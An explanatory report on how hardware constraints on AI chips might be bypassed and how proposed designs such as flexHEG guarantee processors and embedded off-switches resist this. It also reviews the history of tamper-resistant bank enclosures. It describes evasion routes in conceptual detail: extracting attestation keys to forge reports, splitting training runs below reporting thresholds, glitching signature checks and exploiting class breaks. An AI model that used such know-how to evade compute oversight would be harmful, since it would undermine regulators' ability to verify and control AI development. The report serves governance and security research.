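# Can Hardware Constraints on AI Chips Be Bypassed? Side Channels, Fault Injection, Firmware and Supply-Chain Tampering

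## Hardware constraints on AI chips and the ways they can fail

A hardware constraint is a limit on what a computer chip may do, or a check of what it has done, enforced by the chip or a device attached to it. The chips discussed here are the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American firm Nvidia. A constraint could slow a chip once a licence runs out, cap the number of chips that may work together, or produce a signed count of the calculations a chip has performed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls these constraints "hardware-enabled mechanisms". Some of them need no new silicon, only a change to firmware, the low-level code that is stored on a device and runs before or beneath the operating system.

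Milder hardware constraints are already common. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised apps, and online games that use a security chip in the player's computer to catch cheats. For AI chips, the report proposes verification, which lets others check a user's claims about a chip's work, and operating licences, which stop the chip when they lapse.

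The demand for hardware constraints comes from a gap in existing rules. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but developers report the count themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none had an independent technical means of checking such numbers. Export controls have a similar gap, which smugglers exploit. They govern the sale of a chip but do little to show where it goes afterwards.

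Constraints on AI chips are hard to secure because the chip's owner may be the party being constrained. A phone's defences mostly protect its owner from strangers, but a constraint on an AI chip may have to hold against the company or state that bought the chip, supplies its electricity and can remove it from the rack at any time. O'Gara and colleagues warn that "the users themselves could be attackers". CNAS also uses the word "adversary" broadly, to include an ordinary firm trying to get round a regulation.

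Nvidia's data-centre GPUs offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's own operator. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) examines this feature on the H100 chip. The feature's threat model (the list of attacks it is supposed to resist) is fairly demanding, since it allows the attacker to control the host computer, replace the GPU's firmware, tap the connection between GPU and processor, and even remove the card. It leaves out opening the chip package to probe the wiring inside, partly because the attempt would probably ruin the chip. That risk is a fair deterrent to a cloud operator who wants one customer's data from one running machine, but a much weaker one to an attacker who owns ten thousand identical chips and can sacrifice fifty while learning.

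### How a chip can prove what it runs

Suppose a regulator has approved one version of an AI chip's firmware because that version limits how many chips can be linked together. The chip is in a data centre abroad, and the regulator wants to verify remotely that it is running the approved version.

When the chip powers up, it first runs a short program that the manufacturer fixed in read-only memory. No earlier code can check this program, so everything that runs afterwards, including every other security check, depends on it being correct. Engineers call such a component a root of trust.

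The program then loads the firmware from rewritable storage and checks its digital signature. The manufacturer created the signature with a private key that it keeps secret. The chip holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. If even one bit of the firmware has changed since it was signed, the check fails and the chip does not run it. This start-up process is called secure boot.

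Attestation lets someone outside the data centre, such as a regulator, check a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it runs. During start-up, each layer of code computes a fingerprint of the next layer, a short number that changes if the code changes, before handing over control. The regulator sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns it with the fingerprints, signed with a private key unique to that chip. The regulator confirms the signature through the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones. The random number guards against the replay of an earlier genuine response.

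*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines the standard terms for attestation. The chip is the attester and its answer is evidence. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. In the example, the regulator is both verifier and relying party. The document also lists a use case in which a manufacturer wants to keep a machine-learning model secret from the customer who bought the device, so using attestation to protect against a device's owner is an established idea.

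The H100 already has most of this chain. According to Gu and colleagues, a small security processor goes through secure boot and then checks Nvidia's signature on further firmware before starting it. Nvidia burns an identity key into each chip's fuses during manufacture, and the key that signs attestation reports derives from a chain of identities rooted in the silicon. Nvidia has published little about how the parts interact, so the team inferred much of this from intercepted messages and the company's patents. The lack of documentation is itself a weakness for a regulator. Performance is less of an obstacle than it was. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of about 1 to 3% when running well-configured models under this protection on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, and 10 to 13% when training on eight of them.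 They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, and they assumed that the protection works.

Secure boot and attestation have different weak points. Secure boot checks firmware with a public key, which doesn't need to be secret, so an attacker has to make the check misfire, exploit a mistake in the code that performs it, or substitute another key. Attestation relies on a private key stored on the chip, which is in the owner's possession. Anyone who extracts that key can sign whatever fingerprints the regulator hopes to see. Even without an attack, secure boot can accept flawed firmware, because a valid signature proves only that the manufacturer issued it. An old version with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature, so the CNAS proposal includes a security module that would block a chip until it has up-to-date firmware.

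That module is a safety coprocessor, a small processor that is separate from the AI chip's computing cores and monitors or restricts them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) centres its flexHEG proposal on such a coprocessor, which it calls a guarantee processor.

### Switched off, forged or bypassed

A constraint can fail in three ways, and the remedies have little in common.

An attacker can disable a hardware constraint on an AI chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe a scheme that combines a licence, a meter that counts the chip's work and a throttle that slows the chip when the licence expires. In principle, the issuer can prevent counterfeiting by signing each licence, reuse by numbering it, and sharing by tying it to one device. But the meter and the throttle are physical circuits in the owner's possession. If the meter undercounts or the throttle never engages, the chip can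 run at full speed beyond what its licence allows, even if the licence is genuine.

A hardware constraint can work as designed and still produce false evidence. In one proposal for locating chips, trusted servers send a chip a challenge and time its signed reply. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. But if the owner copies the signing key to a second chip in a permitted country, the second chip can answer for the first. The regulator then has the wrong location for the first chip, which may be anywhere.

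An owner can also avoid a constraint by doing the work where it does not apply, even if every chip behaves as designed and every report is accurate. If direct links between chips are capped, for example, the owner can pass data more slowly through the ordinary connection to the host processor. Another way is to split a job into smaller ones. Ansari cites a RAND model in which the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each, all below a reporting threshold. A third way is to use older chips built before any constraint existed, and the supply of these grows for as long as manufacturers ship chips without one.

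Stronger physical protection around the chip makes it harder to disable a constraint and, if it also protects the key, to forge reports. It does not help when the work has moved elsewhere. An owner who disables a constraint on a chip that must report regularly will usually have to forge the reports as well, so a design that makes forgery hard can expose tampering it could not prevent.

### Four means of attack

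A side channel leaks information through timing, power use, emissions or memory traffic rather than through the intended output. For example, a circuit draws slightly different current depending on the data it handles, and an attacker who records enough of these differences can work out the data. In *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a review from MIT and Boston University, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) note that the many parallel calculations on an AI chip tend to blur such signals. That offers little protection here, because the target would usually be the small circuit that signs the chip's reports.

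Fault injection means causing a brief error in a chip, for example by disturbing its supply voltage, to defeat a security check. A well-timed disturbance can make the processor skip the instruction that rejects an invalid signature. Lasers and electromagnetic pulses can have similar effects.

Firmware modification alters or replaces the code that enforces the constraint. The attacker looks for a mistake in the signature check or an update path that the check does not cover, and often needs only software access to the machine.

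Supply-chain tampering happens between a chip's design and its delivery to the user. The best-known form is the hardware trojan, a malicious change made to a circuit during design or manufacture. A careful attacker makes the trojan respond only to a rare trigger, so that the chip passes ordinary factory tests.

These categories are only a rough guide to the access an attack requires. Side channels and fault injection usually call for physical contact, but Lee and colleagues list exceptions: power readings taken through a monitoring interface meant for software, and Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. An attacker with physical access can also use tools unavailable through software, such as an interposer, a device placed between two components to observe or alter the signals between them.

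### Who is attacking

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties, and mostly look for logical weaknesses, such as weak secure boot, flaws in the licence check, or ways to disguise workloads. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions can also use power analysis and voltage disturbance on selected chips, with equipment anyone can buy. Nation states have semiconductor laboratories that can cut into a chip and rewire it with a focused ion beam. Ansari thinks it implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and considers a backdoor planted during design, manufacturing or packaging the more serious danger because it would affect a whole production run.

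The tiers are Ansari's judgement and are not based on a count of actual attacks. The lowest tier looks too mild for AI chips. The commercial actors who matter most are AI developers that spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training, and only law and reputation stop such a firm from hiring people with the skills that Ansari assigns to the next tier up. O'Gara and colleagues point out that tools such as electron microscopes and ion beams are also getting cheaper.

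Attackers in any tier can also differ in two other ways. The first is whether they have physical access to the device (hands-on) or work only through code, possibly remotely (software-only). The second is whether they need the tampering to stay hidden (covert) or don't care who finds out (overt). CNAS uses a finer scale of minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, but the most important difference is whether discovery hurts the attacker.

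The protection a chip needs depends on who might tamper with it. A tamper-evident device is built so that interference leaves traces an inspector can find. This is useful against a treaty member that wants to look compliant, provided somebody inspects, but useless against a buyer of smuggled chips, who expects no inspector. Protecting against that buyer requires a tamper-responsive device, which erases its keys or disables itself when someone interferes with it. Ansari considers tamper evidence sufficient for states, but other authors disagree.

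### One break or a hundred thousand

*Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) popularised the term "class break" for the worst outcome, in which one attack, once found, defeats every device of the same design. Schneier uses hotel locks as an example. Picking a mechanical lock takes time and skill and opens only one door, but a single design flaw in electronic locks may let someone make a card that opens every door and share the method with people who have no skill.

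If finding an attack costs F and applying it to each chip costs m, bypassing the constraints on N chips costs F + N × m. O'Gara and colleagues put the size of a leading developer's training cluster at more than 100,000 H100s. If a hands-on attack takes one technician one day per chip and never fails, 100,000 chips would take 274 technician-years. A state could do this, but it would be slow, expensive and hard to keep secret. In a class break, m is close to zero, so the total cost barely depends on N.

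A class break also defeats inspection for physical tampering. If an owner has opened 5% of its chips and the damage always shows, an inspector who examines 100 chips at random has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one opened chip. If the owner has instead exploited a firmware flaw on every chip, the seals are all intact and the inspector finds no damage.

Ansari's point that physical attacks do not scale holds only where the physical work has to be repeated for each chip. An attacker may destroy a few dozen chips in a laboratory to extract a key that all chips share, or to find a mistake in the read-only start-up code, and could then distribute the attack as a file. Some goals do not require compromising many chips. O'Gara and colleagues observe that a handful of compromised chips could connect clusters that are supposed to stay separate, carrying only the combined results of each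 training step, while all the other chips remain untouched.

Designers can limit how many chips a single break affects. If every chip has its own key, a stolen key can be used to impersonate only that chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of separate security blocks on each chip, out of concern that firmware-based switches have single points of failure, though identical blocks could still share a flaw. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design between chips, and note that data centres replace their AI chips every two or three years, so a break becomes less useful as the affected hardware is retired. Until then, the manufacturer can fix a firmware flaw with an update if the owner can be made to install it, but a flaw in the read-only code stays in every chip already sold.

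## Two proposed designs: a separate guarantee processor and embedded off-switches

The flexHEG proposal enforces constraints on an AI chip with a single guarantee processor, sealed in an enclosure with the chip. The embedded off-switch design instead spreads the constraint through the AI chip itself, as thousands of tiny circuits that each stop working unless they have permission. James Petrie worked on both designs, so most of the published numbers come from him and his collaborators.

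FlexHEG grew out of an idea of David Dalrymple's. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues described an early version in *Interim Report* (2024), and a three-part study for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency followed in April 2025. FlexHEG is meant to let a developer or a state prove things about its use of AI chips without revealing its models, for instance that it trained a model with fewer than an agreed number of operations.

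### How the guarantee processor checks a chip's work

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a general layout in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, all its memory and the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor can read and encrypt the data going in and out, and sign statements about it. If the parties want enforcement as well as evidence, it can also block work that breaks a rule.

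Petrie and Aarne (2025) work through the engineering in *Part II* of the same study. They want a processor simple enough for outsiders to audit, which a modern GPU is not. The processor's designers would publish the circuit and the code, and a suspicious government could compare the published circuit with scans of randomly chosen chips.

The guarantee processor is far too slow to repeat everything the AI chip does, so it checks a sample. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to redo the work of one of that chip's 192 processing units. The developer's software declares each operation ("multiply these two matrices", "send the result there"), and the guarantee processor recomputes a random portion and compares the answers. Even if it checks only one operation in 192, a developer who falsifies 1,000 operations has only about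 a 0.5% chance of escaping detection ((191/192)^1000).

Large training runs spread the work over thousands of chips, so each guarantee processor can monitor only part of it. To count operations across a cluster, Petrie and Aarne propose sending the counts along with the data. Each guarantee processor would keep a list of the chips whose work could have fed into its own, with the highest count it has received for each, and send the list with everything it transmits. A single running total would count some work twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and passes it back, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of 3,000. Separate entries avoid this, and the list for a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

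A developer could try to evade the limit on operations per run by stopping just short of it, saving the partly trained model, and loading it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne propose either requiring an auditor to approve incoming data or imposing a long delay on it. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10^27 operations.

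### The interlock and the price of encryption

These checks fail if the guarantee processor receives false data. A device in a spare slot can read the memory of the accelerator (a GPU or other chip specialised for AI arithmetic), but the data passes through several components in the owner's possession, and a skilled owner might substitute other values on the way. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the accelerator, so the owner cannot route traffic around it. The designers also don't have to trust or even understand the accelerator's internals, which helps if the manufacturer won't share its plans.

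The interlock has to encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure, or the owner could read and alter it on the wire. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power this would take. They consider AES-GCM, which uses roughly 75 operations per byte, 50 to encrypt the data and 25 to let the recipient check that nobody has changed it. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 simple integer operations a second. NVLink, the fast connection between neighbouring Nvidia chips, carries up to 900 gigabytes a second, so encrypting all of it would take 900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15), or about 3% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting traffic to the high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, at about 3,000 gigabytes a second, would take 11%. Encrypting the slower PCIe connection to the wider network, at 128 gigabytes a second, would take about 0.5%.

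These are order-of-magnitude figures, and a dedicated encryption circuit could take over the load, but they help in deciding where the enclosure wall should go. Putting the memory inside the wall avoids the 11% load. A wall around one accelerator leaves NVLink traffic crossing it, at about 3%, while a wall around a whole rack leaves only the slower network traffic. A year later, Ansari still called the performance penalty of passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor an open question. The 75-operation estimate doesn't settle it because it covers computing effort and provides little information about delay.

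Petrie and Aarne favour building the interlock into the network card because this would be faster to deploy. Amazon already replaces that card with its own version in some Nvidia racks. But in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 Blackwell chips exchange data over NVLink and use network cards only for traffic beyond the rack, so an interlock in the card would miss everything the chips send one another. The card can read the chips' memory directly, but then an owner may be able to falsify the readings again. Sealing the entire rack would solve that problem but leave a much larger enclosure to defend.

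### Four ways to build it

Petrie and Aarne compare four versions of flexHEG, from new silicon to ordinary software.

| Version | What changes | Security | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | The manufacturer builds the guarantee processor into the chip or its circuit board | Best, because signals that stay inside a chip are hard to alter | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| Retrofitted | A third party adds a device, or replaces one such as the network card, and fits an enclosure | Lower, because an attacker may be able to detach the device | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
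| Firmware | The manufacturer signs new code for processors already on the chip | Limited by the secure boot the chip already has | 2 to 4 years for a full system if integration is easy |
| Software | Monitoring code runs on the host computer inside a TEE | Weakest against an owner with physical access | Shortest, with no figure given |

Petrie and Aarne calculate the range for the integrated version by adding two periods. They roughly estimate that manufacturers would take one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier, a figure they take from the research institute Epoch AI. If work started in late 2026, both periods would be over between mid-2030 and late 2034. The integrated version cannot meet their goal of deployment by 2027, in time for the big data-centre construction of the late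 2020s. CNAS estimated a similar total of five and a half to eight years.

The versions that could arrive sooner rely on protections that manufacturers built for other purposes. The firmware version is only as strong as secure boot, which researchers have defeated on other devices by fault injection (also called glitching). The software version depends on the TEEs of Intel and AMD processors. The Hacker News, a security news site, describes an attack on those TEEs called DDRop that uses an interposer costing less than $200.

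The software version also can't enforce anything. An owner can avoid the monitoring by running different software, and the only consequence is a missing record. Petrie and Aarne think this may be enough for a domestic regulator, because a company would struggle to hide a serious effort to cheat. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is a little more hopeful and argues that TEEs can already protect smaller models on existing hardware, though not yet frontier systems.

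### Where flexHEG is exposed

An owner who can't alter the measurements might still disguise the work. If the guarantee processor recognises forbidden jobs by their general pattern, an owner who doesn't mind being caught can keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passes. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing several sources, such as memory contents, network traffic and power use, so that a disguised job has to look permitted in all of them. An existing prototype takes high-resolution power measurements, which are hard to fake without altering the hardware. Petrie and Aarne leave open how far an attacker could get by falsifying memory readings while the network readings stayed accurate.

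**Updates.** New rules would need signatures from a set number of parties. If five of seven states had to sign, an attacker would need five signing keys to push through a weakened rule, but any three states could block a security fix by refusing to sign it. Owners may also decline to install the fix. The remedy is a licence that requires a minimum firmware version, and Petrie and colleagues suggest an update about every three months. An owner could therefore exploit a publicly known flaw for up to three months. Some states might also ask for a permanent fallback, a basic level of service that nobody can revoke. Any security flaw in the fallback would remain unless the owner agreed to fix it.

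Anyone who extracts a guarantee processor's private key can sign false reports in its name, a weakness it shares with attestation. Traffic between chips is also vulnerable. In training, one chip often sends the same data to many others, so each sender uses a single encryption key for all its receivers. An attacker who breaks into one receiver gets the keys of every chip that sends to it, and can read their traffic or impersonate them. Petrie and Aarne propose that each sender occasionally sign a digest of its past messages with its private key, which would expose the impersonation afterwards.

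A three-month licence does little to limit use if the owner can make it last longer. The guarantee processor could use a real-time clock, but the clock would have to stay accurate even though the owner controls the power supply. It could instead count processor cycles, but then an owner could leave chips idle and use the saved cycles long after the issuer stopped renewing licences. Petrie and Aarne would require usage reports to detect this.

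The enclosure wall has to keep people out while letting heat escape, and a Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts. Either the wall is a very thin layer between the chip and its cooler, or air or liquid has to pass through it. Repairs are as difficult a problem as heat, because technicians can't easily maintain an enclosure that nobody may open, and if they open it routinely, an attacker can pass tampering off as maintenance. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected stops to hardware.

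If someone breaks in, the enclosure can erase the keys or destroy the chip, for instance by discharging a capacitor through it. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely. A less destructive variant derives a key from the electrical properties of the enclosure wall and uses it to encrypt the chip's firmware, so that a breach makes the firmware unreadable. But an attacker would need to get a readable copy of the firmware only once, and a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak one. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they can't say at what cost per device. Researchers have already defeated the protections on an older IBM security coprocessor.

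**Diverted chips.** If a third party fits the guarantee processor after manufacture, anyone who diverts the accelerator before then gets an unconstrained chip without having to attack anything. Building the guarantee processor into the same piece of silicon as the accelerator closes this gap.

A state that expects to be bound by the system may also help build it, and could plant a weakness, such as an enclosure that one particular kind of laser can breach. Petrie and Aarne suggest using guarantee processors from three manufacturers, giving them identical instructions and acting on the majority result. This makes it harder for one bad supplier to disable the rules, but may make it easier for one to sabotage the chip.

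### Thousands of small switches

An attacker who gets into a flexHEG enclosure without setting off the alarm has only one guarantee processor left to defeat. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (September 2025), Petrie tries to remove that single point of failure. He is concerned more with chip theft and diversion than with treaty verification. The main adversary he considers is a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, and the harder case is a hostile state.

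Petrie would scatter thousands of security blocks through the chip, each controlling a small but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right at a junction. Each block would stop its operation unless someone kept renewing its permission. He chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in a shielded building with no internet connection, but a chip that depends on renewals stops when they cease.

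At power-on, every block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key hardwired into its circuit and, if the signature is valid, adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and the block halts at zero. An old licence is useless unless the block generates the same number again, and Petrie puts the chance of that at about 10^-25.

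Unlike attestation, the scheme stores no secret on the chip, only a public key, so an owner who reads the key out of the silicon gains nothing.

Even thousands of off-switch blocks would use only a small share of a chip's transistors. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, at roughly four transistors per gate, and Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use 4 × 10^8 transistors, or 0.5% of the 8 × 10^10 on an H100.

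### Does the attacker have to defeat every block?

Petrie writes in his introduction that an attacker would have to get past "every single security block" without damaging the chip. Later he writes that the attacker would have to disable "the majority" of them. Which claim is right depends on whether the chip can do useful work with some of its parts missing.

An attacker who spent a billion dollars physically editing 10,000 chips, one block at a time, would have $100,000 per chip, or $10 for each of a chip's 10,000 blocks. That is very little for rewiring a circuit with an ion beam. Reliability is an even bigger obstacle. If each edit succeeded 99.9% of the time, the chance of completing all 10,000 would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. With only 5,000 edits, it would be about 1 in 150. Petrie adds that the smallest features on current AI chips are finer than most ion-beam tools can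 resolve, and that he would place the security transistors right beside the logic they control, so that a slip would ruin the chip.

This arithmetic assumes the blocks are independent, which is false for many of the attacks Petrie considers. The last column of the table gives the consequence for each attack.

| Attack | Petrie's main countermeasures | Do more blocks mean more work for the attacker? |
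|---|---|---|
| Editing circuits with an ion beam | Security transistors beside essential logic, duplicate counters | Yes |
| Voltage or laser glitching | Random timing, glitch detectors | Yes, unless one disturbance affects many blocks |
| Extracting secrets | No secrets in the main design, unique ones in variants | Yes, in the variants |
| Reusing a licence | A new random number each time | No, if the number generators share a fault |
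| Using parts of the chip that no block controls | Audit of the chip's layout | No |
| Breaking the signature method | Several methods, some resistant to quantum computers | Only if the blocks use different methods |
| Stealing the authorisation key | Signatures from several parties, separate keys for batches of chips | No |
| Planting a backdoor in design or manufacture | Audit of the design, dissection of sample chips | No |

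All ten thousand copies of the block share any mistake in its design. If the signature check accepts some malformed licence, an attacker can send malformed licences to every block on every chip of that model, which makes the flaw a class break. Petrie proposes mixing different kinds of block. Some would use a counter in place of random numbers, some a different signature method, and some no cryptography at all, only a long secret that the authoriser reveals a piece at a time. The protection then depends on the number of different designs, which might be five or six, and hardly at all on the number of blocks.

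The variants also have drawbacks. Blocks that check licences with a shared secret key reintroduce the risk that someone extracts the key. The block without cryptography becomes less secure over time because each licence reveals part of its secret. Petrie calculates that about half the secret would be public after five years, and that an attacker could then forge a licence for a block with roughly a year of guessing.

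A stolen authorisation key is worse, because the thief can sign a valid licence for any random number from any block that trusts the key. Renewing licences daily for 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would take only about 12,000 signatures a second, which a group of servers could handle. Petrie's design wires the public key into the silicon to prevent tampering, so nobody can replace it after the theft. He proposes splitting control of the key among several parties and using different keys for different batches. Different keys are harder to provide when the key is wired in, because every chip made from the same set of manufacturing masks has the same wiring.

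Nvidia, which would have to build such blocks and has commercial reasons not to, raises a similar objection in *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware*, arguing that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The argument has little force for ion-beam attacks but considerable force for a stolen key, especially if the thief wants to stop other people's chips. Petrie lists deliberately destroying all copies of the key as an attack, since it would permanently shut down every chip, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in widely separated places.

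Backdoors also defeat the redundancy, because a designer or factory employee who changes the master copy of the block changes all ten thousand. Petrie's harder threat model covers such attacks, since it includes states that take part in chip design and manufacture. His countermeasures, auditing the final design and dissecting a sample of finished chips, work the same whether the chip has one block or ten thousand.

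Voltage glitching falls somewhere between ion-beam edits and stolen keys. An attacker would have to upset thousands of circuits, and if a glitch only tricks a block into accepting one false licence, the attacker must repeat it whenever the allowance runs out. A glitch that corrupted the allowance counter might last much longer. Ansari's main objection is that 40,000 transistors is a tight budget once designers add glitch detectors, cryptography that takes the same time whatever the data, and random masking, which hides the data a circuit is handling from anyone measuring its power use. He bases this on experience with smartcards and payment terminals, where such defences require space, power and design effort.

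The objection is sound for glitching but weaker for side channels, at least in the main design, where checking a signature involves no secret for an attacker to measure. Ansari doesn't estimate how much larger a hardened block would be. If it were ten times larger, 10,000 blocks would take 5% of an H100's transistors, and a designer could accept that or fit 1,000 blocks and stay at 0.5%. With 1,000 blocks and edits that succeed 99.9% of the time, an ion-beam attack would work on about one chip in three, though it would still require 1,000 precise edits per chip.

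### Concentrated or distributed

According to Ansari, a single guarantee processor in an enclosure is easier to harden than distributed blocks because all the defensive effort goes into one perimeter, but it is also a single point of failure. Distributed blocks provide redundancy, but each is exposed on the chip's surface, with no shared enclosure to protect it. He leans towards enclosed guarantee processors for international verification. For domestic rules in the near term, he would adapt the performance counters already in H100s, though he rates them the weakest option against a determined attacker because firmware can access them.

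An off-switch can stop a chip but doesn't record what the chip has computed, so it is little help to a treaty inspector who wants to know how large a training run was. FlexHEG can provide that information. Nobody can add security blocks to existing chips, so the off-switch has no quick retrofit version and would take years, as integrated flexHEG would. A manufacturer could combine the designs, and Petrie suggests an enclosure as an extra layer around chips with embedded blocks.

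There is little experimental evidence for either design. In April 2026, Ansari classed flexHEG and hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. In September, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described chips that cannot run without authorisation as a proposal.

The nearest thing to a 2026 prototype is a Princeton senior thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). Forzani built a kill switch into the circuit descriptions of TinyGPU and VortexGPU and showed that it accepted genuine commands and rejected replayed ones. The added circuit needs about 1,376 clock cycles to check a command and would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. This low overhead is encouraging, but unlike Petrie's design, the switch stores a secret key on the chip and waits for a command to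 stop, so an owner can keep the chip running by blocking the command. Forzani tried hiding the command in ordinary-looking sentences for the AI model to process, but found that statistical analysis could pick them out. A second Princeton thesis, *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), deals with limiting AI performance through the internal design of the processor.

Forzani's tests checked whether the circuit worked as intended and did not include attempts to break a manufactured chip. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test in which hired attackers (a red team) try to defeat either flexHEG or the embedded off-switch.

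## Sealed enclosures and tamper-evident seals: the IBM coprocessor and the Los Alamos tests

An enclosure like the one in the flexHEG design must destroy something valuable when someone breaks in. Banks have used such devices for decades to protect the keys that secure cash-machine PINs, and researchers have spent years attacking them. Seals, which only show that someone has been inside, are cheaper but have a much worse security record.

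### A wall that is also a sensor

Early bank devices, known as hardware security modules, were small computers in metal boxes with switches on the lid. Opening the lid cut the power to the memory that held the keys, which erased them. Anderson (2020), in *Tamper Resistance*, describes how the design changed as attackers improved. When attackers cut through the case, manufacturers added light sensors and tilt switches. A maintenance engineer could disable those on one visit and take the keys on the next, so manufacturers cast the sensitive parts in a block of epoxy. But a patient attacker could scrape the epoxy away with a knife and place a probe on a chip.

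Manufacturers therefore enclosed high-end devices in a wall that detects damage to itself. In the IBM 4758, a card for an ordinary PC that cost about $4,000, the wall was a urethane sheet containing four overlapping zigzag conducting tracks. IBM set the sheet in a chemically similar material, so anybody who tried to strip the covering was likely to break a track. A circuit inside monitored the tracks and erased the keys if one broke. The keys were stored in memory that loses its contents without power, and batteries powered the card when the PC was off.

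Cold undermines this arrangement because memory of this type keeps its contents for several seconds after the power goes if it is below about −20 °C, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. An attacker could freeze the device, cut through the wall and read the keys before they faded. The 4758 therefore erased its keys when it got too cold or detected X-rays, which can burn data into memory. Aluminium shielding and a filter on the power supply reduced side-channel leaks.

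Sensors like these cause false alarms. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, and Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that had wiped themselves by the time they arrived. Some wire barriers can also be defeated. In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov used acid etching and masking to expose a live, battery-powered chip behind wires set in epoxy, though the chip was in a small security token with simpler protection than the 4758's.

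The US government certifies such devices under the FIPS 140 standard, which has four levels. Utimaco, which sells these modules, says in *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* that a Level 4 device must stop an attack as it happens, withstand extremes of temperature and voltage, and identify its operators by more than one method. The version in force when IBM built the 4758 also required mathematical checks of the design, known as formal methods. The 4758 was the first product to reach Level 4.

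The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is large because IBM engineers originally proposed six levels, and the standard took only the first three and the last. Anderson writes that experts could often break Level 3 devices easily. A law that required "FIPS-certified" enclosures for AI chips without naming a level would therefore guarantee little security.

### An intact box and a stolen key

In November 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton showed how to get keys out of a 4758 without touching its enclosure, as described in the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001). On the card, banks ran IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), software that accepts commands to create, combine, use and export keys. Most of the important keys were for triple DES, an encryption method whose 112-bit keys are far too long to guess. But CCA also allowed triple-DES keys with two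 identical halves, which are only as strong as the 56-bit keys of the older DES method, and it would export a strong key encrypted under one of these weak ones. Anyone who guessed the weak key could then decrypt the strong one.

The attacker had to be an insider with permission to combine parts of keys and about 20 minutes at the device. CCA was supposed to require at least two people for anything sensitive, but this insider could act alone. The guessing took about two days on a $995 circuit board. Clayton and Bond's later paper, *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, cut the time at the device to a single 10-minute session. The attack yielded every exportable key on the card, including keys from which a thief could calculate the PINs of tens of thousands of accounts.

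IBM had known about this type of attack for almost a year. In February 2002 it released a repaired version of CCA that stopped strong keys from being exported encrypted under weak ones and prevented a single person from tampering with a key. The update also included settings that switched the repairs off, for customers upgrading for other reasons.

IBM replied that a bank following normal precautions would never give an insider the opportunity, and that the card's certification was unaffected. Bond and Clayton agreed that the certification was unaffected, but complained that this was because it did not cover CCA. According to the University of Cambridge account, the hardware and firmware had Level 4 validation and the operating system had Level 3, but CCA had none. Arnold (2002), in *Re*, a mailing-list post from IBM, added that there were no reported attacks on a 4758 by this method. That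 is weak evidence that none had occurred, because the theft would have left no trace on the card.

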